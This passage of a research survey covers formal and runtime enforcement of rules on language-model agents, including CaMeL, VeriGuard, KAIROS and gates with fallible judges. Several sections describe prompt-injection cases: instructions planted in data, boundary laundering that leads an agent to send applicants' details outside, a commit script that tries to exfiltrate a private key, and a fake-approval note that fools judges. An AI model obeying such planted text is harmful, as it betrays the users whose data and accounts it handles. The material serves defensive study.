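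In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that assumes the worst value in a range of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence. At 95% confidence, the robot would need about 300 crossings without a slip before such a shield could allow the next one. They prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe across the whole range. In their experiments, an existing method based on single estimates could break the safety limit, while theirs stayed within it and let the agent earn more reward as the data grew.

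The robot needs a source for its 300 crossings, such as a simulator or earlier operation. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield updates its estimates while the agent acts, so it can start strict and relax later. The shield still requires the possible outcomes of each action in advance.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a learned model to predict how a system will move and how uncertain each prediction is. The shield allows an action only if a fallback controller could very probably return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The total allowed risk is divided among the steps, so keeping it below 1% over 1,000 steps, for example, limits each step to a risk of at most 0.001%. But the method needs a fallback controller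 and a region where that controller is known to work from the start, so engineers still have to understand part of the system beforehand.

Large learned world models do not remove this need. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that they can predict well but usually do not represent the assumptions and uncertainty limits that a safety argument depends on.

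### What would an office or coding agent need?

All these designs need a model of what actions do, a state the monitor can measure, and a safe fallback. Software agents have these to different degrees.

| Requirement | Braking vehicle | Coding agent on an isolated copy | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of what actions do | Equations of motion | Partial, but it can try changes on another copy | Good for payments, poor for people's reactions |
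| Measurable state | Speed and distance | Files and test results | Account balances and permissions, but not what people know |
| Safe fallback | Brake | Stop and restore a saved version | Refuse the next action, but earlier ones may be irreversible |

The coding agent comes closest to meeting the requirements. Its changes can always be undone as long as it can affect only the isolated copy and not the saved version. This is no longer true once it deploys code to a live service, because restoring the old code does not recover customer data that the new code deleted, or undo a leak.

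This approach also suits some office tasks, such as enforcing a spending limit. The state is the total spent so far, each payment adds a known amount, and refusing a payment is usually safe. In a similar medical example from Sha, a patient presses a button to receive painkillers from a pump, and the whole system must be safe even if the patient asks for too much. Emailing customers fits less well, because nobody has a reliable model of how a customer will react.

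Unlike an aircraft, a software agent can usually wait while a monitor takes several minutes over a decision or asks a person. But stopping is not always safe. If an agent moving a company's records to a new system deletes the old ones before the new copy is complete and then stops, some records are gone. A filter that checks only whether the agent has permission to delete files would allow the deletion. A monitor built on the idea of a recoverable set would first require a complete backup and a successful test of restoring it.

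## How is an exact scaffold built around a language-model agent?

Few software agents have a reliable model of what their actions do, so most designs use ordinary code to enforce rules about plans, tool calls and the origin of data. The loosest designs check only the finished plan, while the strictest come with a proof that a rule holds whatever the language model proposes.

### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

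In the simplest design, a model proposes a complete plan and other programs look for faults in it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) called this arrangement LLM-Modulo and the checking programs critics. Suppose a user wants a three-day trip for at most $900. The model writes an itinerary, one critic adds up the prices, and another checks that no flight leaves before the previous one lands. If the total is $960, the model receives that objection and tries again. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), which applied the design to travel, allowed 10 attempts.

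This is output checking, so the system is sound if the critics are correct, but its completeness depends on the model, as *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out. More attempts can make up for a weaker model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), GPT-4o-mini, a small model for its time, reached 97% on one set of problems with 50 rounds of the loop, for $2.48.

The critics need the prices and timetables before the trip starts. An agent that works through someone's mailbox often learns what to do next only by reading a message, so it has no complete plan to submit.

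### Checking each action against a verified policy

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prepare a policy in advance and check the agent's actions against it one at a time. The preparation starts with a request in plain English, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model turns this into a short Python function, which is the policy, and a list of conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, runs automatically written tests, and gives the function to a program verifier called Nagini. Nagini tries to prove

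$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold when the policy $p$ starts, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold when it finishes. Here $C_{\text{post}}$ could state that $p$ returns "allow" only if every recipient has a company address. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work.

Once the agent is running, VeriGuard intercepts each action and runs the policy on it. The policy needs a list of recipients, which a language model extracts from the agent's input and output. The proof does not cover this step. In one example in the model's instructions, the text gives one recipient's address and only the name of another, but the expected list contains both addresses. If the model guesses an address and the email goes to a different one, the policy has checked the wrong recipient.

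The conditions are a second weak point, since a model writes those too. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as reliable as the user's check that the conditions match the request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which models translated English into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

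On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten fields such as finance, VeriGuard stopped every attack on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded. A simpler defence, which uses a language model to check whether an action breaks the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The experiment is therefore good evidence for writing policies as code and testing them, but it does not show how much formal verification contributes.

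Much also depended on what happened after a violation:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Blocking an unsafe action can also lead an agent to try a different one. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result rests on a single study.

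A per-action check also allows harmful actions that break no rule. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into verified checks on tool calls and tests them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Without the checks, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded more than 40% of the time with each of two models. With the checks, by the benchmark's score, a malicious call ran in only three attacks across all four areas. In one of these, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had mentioned, which the policy did not forbid. The checks also let through payments that an attacker had redirected to people the user already paid, and nine cases of deletions that an attacker had ordered, none of which the benchmark's score counted. In each case the agent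 had permission to act, and the check could not detect that an attacker had prompted the action.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

In a *prompt injection* attack, an agent's model treats part of the data as an instruction when it should only read it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this by never showing the data to the model that plans the work.

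Suppose a user asks an agent to email the budget to the accountant, whose address is in a file of notes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail, and the request would pass through them as follows.

A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the file. It writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
notes   = read_file("notes.txt")
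address = extract("the accountant's email address", notes)
send_email(address, attachment="budget.xlsx")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It reads the file and stores the text with a label that records where the text came from and who may read it. On the second line, it passes the text to another model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, here an email address. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the file. Before the third line runs, a policy function written in Python receives the name of the tool, the address, the attachment and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

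Suppose an attacker has added to the notes an instruction to delete the user's mail. The only model that reads the instruction has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything, so the mail is safe. The attacker might instead replace the accountant's address with another. The program would then run as planned and send the budget to the wrong person. Only the policy function can prevent this, for instance by blocking the sending of the budget to anyone outside a list of permitted readers.

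The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, but it cannot determine whether the address is correct. A policy that rejects every recipient taken from an untrusted file blocks both the attack and the user's legitimate request.

CaMeL detects such a refusal only when it reaches the third line. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can detect it before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every possible path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can write a different program. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

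### How well does CaMeL work?

The most complete recent test is in *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. A rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 of those tasks, but four of the attacks succeeded against it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed 75.3% of the same 97 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 88.7%. These figures and those for agents with CaMeL come from different set-ups, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion. In mid-2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) put the completion rate with CaMeL at 67%, which shows how much the result depends on the model, the policies and the adaptation.

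In a better-controlled comparison, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy functions. Without the policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With them, it completed 18 using either model. Five of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them.

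Nearly all the attacks failed even without policies. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain, so fixing the program in advance was enough to defeat it. In one exception, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so that the file's contents could choose among them. With the policies off, this program let an attacker choose which tools the agent called, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

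### What does CaMeL leave open?

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if someone tricks a user into pasting a malicious instruction, that instruction goes straight to the planning model. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that CaMeL does not inspect its final answer, so a summary may repeat an attacker's instruction to a person who then follows it. Someone must also write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools. A program can also reveal a secret indirectly, through the number of times a loop runs or the time a step takes.

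Garby and colleagues found two further leaks in the labelling. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition is false, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The other leak comes from the code that restarts a program after a failure. This code runs outside the interpreter and keeps no labels. Each time a policy stops a program, the failure can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so unlimited restarts can reveal the whole secret.

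CaMeL's developers named a formal treatment as an important next step. Garby and colleagues supply one with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Each value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model, and every step of a program passes the labels on. The interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation because of a secret condition.

### A proof about information flow

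Garby and colleagues prove a form of *noninterference*. The property compares two runs that differ only in data an observer may not see, such as a bank balance. Because a language model's replies are partly random, each run has several possible results, each with its own probability. For programs that always finish, they prove that the probabilities of what the observer sees are the same in both runs, so the results reveal nothing about the balance. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. Lean verified the proof, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model in practice.

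The guarantee is *termination-insensitive*, meaning it allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. Suppose a program prints "done" if the balance is below $1,000 and otherwise runs forever. Its only possible output is "done", so it satisfies the guarantee. But someone who waits long enough without seeing "done" will conclude that the balance is at least $1,000. A run stopped by a policy check also counts as unfinished, so a refusal can reveal information about a secret in the same way.

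The theorem does limit this kind of leak. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the probabilities of what the observer sees in the two cases, and $\operatorname{div}$ is the probability that a run does not finish, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\leq\; \frac{\operatorname{div}(\mu) + \operatorname{div}(\nu)}{2},$$

where the sum runs over everything the observer might see. If a program always finishes for one balance and fails to finish 10% of the time for another, the two sets of results differ by at most 5 percentage points. The limit applies to a single run, which is why Garby and colleagues put the code that retries a failed program inside the language, where labels still apply. The theorem compares final results only, so it also leaves out how long a run takes.

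A system that never relaxed its labels could not do ordinary tasks such as emailing an accountant, so LLMbda has an instruction called *endorse* that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsing is safest when the data can take only a few values. If an agent files an email under one of eight headings and endorses the choice, an attacker who wrote the email can influence at most three bits of what happens next. Endorsing an address or a payment instruction lets the attacker influence far more. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot make secret data public, but it does remove the protection against acting on false data.

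Randori lets its planning model endorse data, but only in the program the model writes before the agent reads anything from outside. The planning model first practises on an artificial copy of the user's account, so errors in its early attempts never expose it to real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies enabled. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the agent resisted this attack but completed fewer tasks (with MiMo-v2.5, 26 instead of 31).

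These results cover one set of tasks with simulated tools. The proof holds only if developers label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. An unreliable planning model could also endorse too much. Still, Randori's results suggest that much of the downside of CaMeL's policies came from having no controlled way to make exceptions.

### Rules that hold for every possible proposal

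LLMbda's theorem is about information, but a business may also have rules such as "never refund an order twice". *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking AI-written hardware, code and text. The method can also determine which of an agent's rules depend on its model. Shashank writes the scaffold's decision logic in a restricted form of Python, which a program translates into a circuit. The model's proposal is a *free input* to this circuit, so it can take any value at every turn. A solver then searches for a sequence of proposals that breaks a rule. If it proves that none exists, the proof also covers proposals that an attacker influences.

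Write $M$ for the scaffold, $A$ for the assumptions about its surroundings, $\varphi$ for a rule, and $C$ for the requirement that the model's own proposals obey the rule. Each rule then falls into one of three classes:

- It is *enforced* if $M \models (A \Rightarrow \varphi)$, meaning that the scaffold satisfies the rule under the assumptions, whatever the model proposes.
- It is *delegated* if that fails but $M \models (A \land C \Rightarrow \varphi)$, meaning that the rule holds only for as long as the model obeys it.
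- It is *broken* if the rule can fail even when the model obeys it.

Suppose an online shop's assistant must get the customer's confirmation before paying a refund. This rule is enforced if the scaffold keeps its own record of confirmations and rejects any refund without one. It is delegated if the scaffold passes every proposed refund to the payment system. A rule that requires the assistant to hand a customer to a person after two failed identity checks is broken if the scaffold allows handoffs only for customers who have passed.

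Shashank tested the method on a returns desk with seven tools, a button for reaching a person, and eleven rules, nine of which the solver could check. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine. It broke the ninth because Shashank had deliberately included two rules that contradicted each other. One required an immediate handoff when the customer pressed the button, and the other required the assistant to first ask whether the customer needed anything else. The solver found the contradiction in 0.18 seconds, before any model had run.

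A plain loop that carried out whatever the model proposed enforced none of the nine rules, delegating them all to the model. The solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund on the opening turn.

Shashank then planted eight one-line bugs in the guarded scaffold. Six of them turned an enforced rule into a delegated one. One, for example, stopped the scaffold from checking that the confirmation was for the same order as the refund. Testing with a model that followed the rules would miss such a bug, because it would matter only when the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instruction.

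In 18 trial conversations, three Claude models played the assistant for a total of 82 turns, and the guarded scaffold never had to block a proposal. All the models ignored a planted note telling them to skip confirmation. Even if every turn were an independent test, zero blocks would be consistent with a forbidden proposal on up to about 3.6% of turns. The scaffold did have to act when the models failed to. After a customer had failed the identity check twice, none of the three models proposed the required handoff, so the scaffold made it.

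The proof also has limits. Shashank has not proved that the translation from Python to the circuit is correct, although the two matched on 6,000 random turns. A rule's class can depend on how a person reads it. For example, the scaffold enforced a rule about refunds above $150 if blocking the refund was enough, but delegated it if the rule also required a handoff. The work covered a single small agent, with bugs that its designer chose.

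### Why protecting each agent does not protect the group

Many systems now split a task among several agents, with one coordinating the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be open to attack even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The coordinator asks a database agent for the records, summarises them, and asks a messaging agent to send the summary.

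An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. Neither the database agent's planning model nor the coordinator's receives it, because both agents handle the records as labelled data. But the coordinator's program inserts the summary into the sentence it sends to the messaging agent, which treats the whole sentence as a request from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore receives the hidden instruction as trusted text. In the experiment, that model added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

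Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because data loses its untrusted label as it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if it has a tool that returns untrusted data and the agents can include tool results in the instructions they send each other.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of labelled values, which it does not. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator has to write something like "send the attached summary to the colleague" and pass the summary separately.

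To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still succeeded were all boundary laundering. The benchmark can no longer show much benefit from protecting the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even when unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

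On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Averaged over the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

No policy functions were active in these experiments, so the losses come mainly from having to write the program before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can call another tool if a result shows that it needs one. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinator's program continued as if the dates were the ones requested. Policies like those in Garby and colleagues' banking tests would probably add to these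 losses.

Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap Garby and colleagues found in how skipped branches are labelled, so the interpreter could still fail to detect that an instruction depends on untrusted data. Even with perfect labels, untrusted data can influence which of the planned branches a program takes. The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, each with one parent, and does not yet extend to agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

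## Which rules can a scaffold enforce on an agent, and which can it not?

Suppose an agent handles a company's mail and payments, and the company wants the scaffold around it to enforce four rules. The rules differ in what evidence would show that the agent had broken them, though they all sound equally simple.

| Rule | What would show a violation |
|---|---|
| Approval: never send a payment before someone approves it | A record that ends in an unapproved payment |
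| Reply: always answer the customer eventually | No finite record |
| Personal data: never send any | One message, if someone can tell that it contains personal data |
| Secrecy: never let a reply depend on a secret | Two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different replies |

### Monitors that can only stop a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it just before a violation. Such a monitor has information about the run so far and the next step, but not about what the program will do after that or what it would have done with other inputs.

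The monitor therefore has to evaluate each run separately and reject a bad one after finitely many steps. It also cannot accept a record that breaks the rule, even if a later step could correct the violation, because the program might end before that step. Schneider showed that rules meeting these conditions are safety properties, so this kind of monitor can enforce no other rules.

The approval rule is a safety property because once an unapproved payment goes out, nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. The monitor enforces the rule by keeping a list of approved payments and blocking any payment that isn't on it.

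The reply rule is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still reply later, so the monitor can never detect a violation that would justify stopping the agent. Stopping it would also guarantee that the customer never gets a reply.

One remedy for rules like this, which Schneider takes from a 1984 paper by Gligor, is to set a maximum waiting time. "Answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a record that runs past the deadline without an answer shows a violation. But *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) points out that a monitor still cannot enforce a deadline by stopping the program, because the violation happens when the clock passes the deadline, and no monitor can stop the clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login, even though it cannot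 prevent the failure or control the clock.

To meet a deadline, the scaffold has to act on its own, as Shashank's returns desk did when it made a handoff that no model had proposed. For example, the scaffold could send a standard reply after 23 hours. This would satisfy a rule that requires some reply, but it might not answer the customer's question.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much it helps to refuse an agent's invalid actions. Their agents worked through projects in which some steps had to wait for others and users cancelled or repeated steps. With the conversation alone, the model Qwen3-235B handled 38% of projects without an error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and telling the model each turn what the project's state implied raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused steps that were blocked, cancelled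 or already done raised it to 98%. These figures are for the model without extra reasoning at each turn. Such a gate can refuse a wrong step but cannot make the agent take a right one, so the errors it leaves include omissions.

Many useful rules for agents are safety properties. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, consider an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses. Its contract limits the addresses it may contact, the types and number of requests it may send, and where its reports may go. They prove that a monitor will keep the agent within the contract if every effect passes through it, even if an attacker controls the model. For instance, if the client's site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor blocks the request to that domain. The limit on reports covers only the information flows that the tools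 declare. The monitor does not inspect the text, so it would miss personal data inside a permitted message.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay an action. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) then proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, even on programs that run forever.

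Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the company's ledger. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to let the payment through, because the entry may still follow. An edit automaton can instead hold the payment while letting the agent continue as if it had gone out. When the agent writes the entry, the automaton releases both. If the agent never writes the entry, the payment is never sent. Databases use the same idea when they make a group of changes visible only once the whole group is complete.

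This works for *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A valid run therefore keeps reaching points where the run so far satisfies the rule, and at each one the monitor can release what it has been holding.

The reply rule does not have this form in a busy office. If each new customer writes before the previous one has an answer, everyone may eventually get a reply even though someone is always waiting. A monitor that held replies until nobody was waiting would hold them forever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that must eventually close every resource they open. An edit automaton can enforce that rule for one resource but not for two.

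A scaffold also can't delay an action when the agent needs its real result. For example, a monitor can't wait for a reply before deciding whether to let the agent send the email.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies delayed release to AI agents. The agent runs inside an isolated virtual machine, and a monitor outside it can release, refuse or defer each file change and network request. A deferred file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see. A deferred request waits at the boundary while the agent receives a stand-in result. If the agent needs the actual result, as when it fetches a web page, KAIROS must decide before sending the request.

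In one example, an online guide for a coding agent includes a step to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits its work. Legitimate guides often include such steps, so refusing every such script would disrupt ordinary work. KAIROS defers the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider, but the written policy blocks the request. The oracle, a separate decision-maker, now has evidence that the script is malicious and discards it before it reaches the real repository.

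Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold for any agent, as long as the isolation works and the model's supplier does not help the attacker. They do not guarantee that KAIROS releases the right effects. The oracle is usually a language model and reads text that an attacker may have written. It can decide only the cases that the policy defers, so it cannot overturn the policy's refusals.

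On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut successful attacks on an agent using GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% with no defence. A stricter version, which refused everything the policy could not approve, was not measurably safer and completed only 42.7%. Deferring those cases instead of refusing them therefore made the agent much more useful, with little or no loss of security. In a separate test with another model, an attacker who could rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. All these tests used simulated tools and an adapter in place of the virtual machine, so they measure the quality of KAIROS's decisions but don't test how well it isolates the agent.

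Holding actions back can also disrupt the agent's work. In a set of open-ended tasks under attack, those that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, while those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%. KAIROS cannot erase a refused action from the agent's memory, so it has to notify the agent that the action never took place.

### Comparing runs that differ only in a secret

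Delay doesn't help with the secrecy rule, because even the complete record of a run may not show whether the agent broke it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings and is allowed to reveal which times are free but not why the others are taken. The agent offers slot 10 when a busy slot in the calendar is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so neither offer looks wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the offer.

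Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \text{ and } D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')), \text{ then } \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the request and other non-secret input, $\mathrm{hi}$ is the private information, and $D$ selects the part of $\mathrm{hi}$ that the reply may depend on. The agent discloses $\mathrm{obs}$, and $\alpha$ keeps the aspects of $\mathrm{obs}$ that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers.

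Any single run satisfies this condition because it matches itself. A monitor that judges runs one at a time therefore raises a false alarm whenever it rejects one, so if it never raises a false alarm, it never detects a violation of this rule. A more capable model does not change this.

Pandey and colleagues also gave the scheduling example to nine language models. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked an action in 30 trials. The ninth blocked one in three trials, and in one trial of a harmless control. When the same models received both runs together, eight detected the leak in every trial and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30.

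A scaffold can enforce the secrecy rule by adopting a stricter rule that a monitor can check from a single run. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read a file, but the ban also blocks many harmless messages. LLMbda's labels apply a finer-grained version of this idea.

Another option is to run the agent several times with different secrets and compare the replies. Because the replies are partly random, this gives only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a leak in up to 3.7% of cases. Their first analysis had wrongly reported a leak because it counted a word that appeared more often in one condition, although the agent had offered the same slots in both.

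For the office agent, the simplest solution is often to keep the secret from the model that writes the reply. The scaffold can give that model a list of free times without the reasons for the busy ones. The reply then cannot depend on those reasons, but the model also can't use them for legitimate purposes, such as working out which meeting would be easy to move.

### Which rules can a gate enforce exactly?

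*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that must decide on each action before it happens and cannot hold it for later. The gate has the record of effects so far, the proposed action, and correct answers to a fixed set $\Pi$ of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a manager has approved the payment. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another.

Ray requires the gate to be sound, so that no sequence of proposals can lead to a violation. It must also be *transparent*, meaning it changes nothing if the agent's proposals already obey the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a gate could enforce any prohibition by blocking everything.

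Let $P$ be a rule that at least one run satisfies, and let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite records that do not yet violate it. For deterministic gates whose tests have a given form $\mathcal{T}$, Ray proves that

$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

The last condition means that a *register automaton* can recognise the good records using the tests in $\mathcal{T}$ and the answers in $\Pi$. A register automaton is a finite-state machine that can also store data, such as a recipient's name, and keep counters. If the gate may be any computer program, the condition is that a program given the same answers can decide whether a record is good.

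One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the record out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The gate prevents every violation and never blocks a run that obeys the rule.

For the other half, suppose a gate enforces $P$ although $P$ is not a safety property. Then some infinite run $x$ breaks $P$, but every finite beginning of $x$ can be extended to a run that obeys $P$. Let the agent propose the actions of $x$ one by one. At each step, the record plus the proposed action is one of these beginnings, so a transparent gate must allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness. So $P$ must be a safety property. The gate also gives us the automaton, which reads a record action by action and rejects it at the first action the gate would not allow.

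An edit automaton can enforce the ledger rule, but a gate cannot. Here $x$ is a payment that never gets a ledger entry. The gate has to allow the payment because an entry may follow, and it cannot reverse the payment if none does. Letting the gate substitute actions does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. A gate can, however, enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping one counter per recipient per day.

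### Rules that only a fallible judge can apply

Ray's theorem would also cover the personal-data rule if $\Pi$ included a correct answer to "does this message contain personal data?" In practice, a language model or other classifier scores the message, and the gate blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless messages. For any given rate of missed violations, the scores set a minimum rate of false blocks, however the gate uses them.

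The remaining guarantee is a limit on risk. The developer collects examples of violations and sets the judge's threshold using *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that accounts for the small number of examples. Suppose an episode has at most $H$ actions and the company accepts a probability $\delta$ of a violation per episode. Dividing this risk among the actions, as Goodall's shield does among its steps, means the judge may miss each violation with probability at most $\delta/H$.

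With $H = 20$ actions per episode and a 5% limit for the whole episode, the judge may miss at most 5%/20 = 0.25% of violations. The standard calibration method needs at least 399 examples to support a rate that low, even if the judge catches every one. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the limit by $H$ but requires examples of whole episodes.

The guarantee holds on average over episodes and over the examples that the developer collected. It also assumes that future violations resemble those examples. Some violations will get through. If the data do not support a useful threshold, the method may satisfy the limit by blocking everything.

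This happened when Ray tested 23 judges on short instructions, 35 of which were malicious. With a 5% limit on misses, the method blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. This was probably due more to the sample size than to the judges' quality, because each calibration used only half of the 35 malicious examples, and the standard method needs at least 19 to support a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

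An attacker can weaken the guarantee further by changing the text that the judge reads. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at each step, the limit on risk becomes $\delta + H\eta$. In the 20-action example, an increase of one percentage point per action would raise the limit from 5% to 25%.

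A gate's error rates on recorded actions may not predict its results in use, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray ran an agent through 949 attacks with and without a gate. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a separate comparison on 389 cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without this second gate, and 22 only with it.

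Enforcement can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks when it relies on fallible judgement. On one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' gate had to judge from free text whether a task was due, and a smaller agent did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone.

### No rulebook admits every safe program

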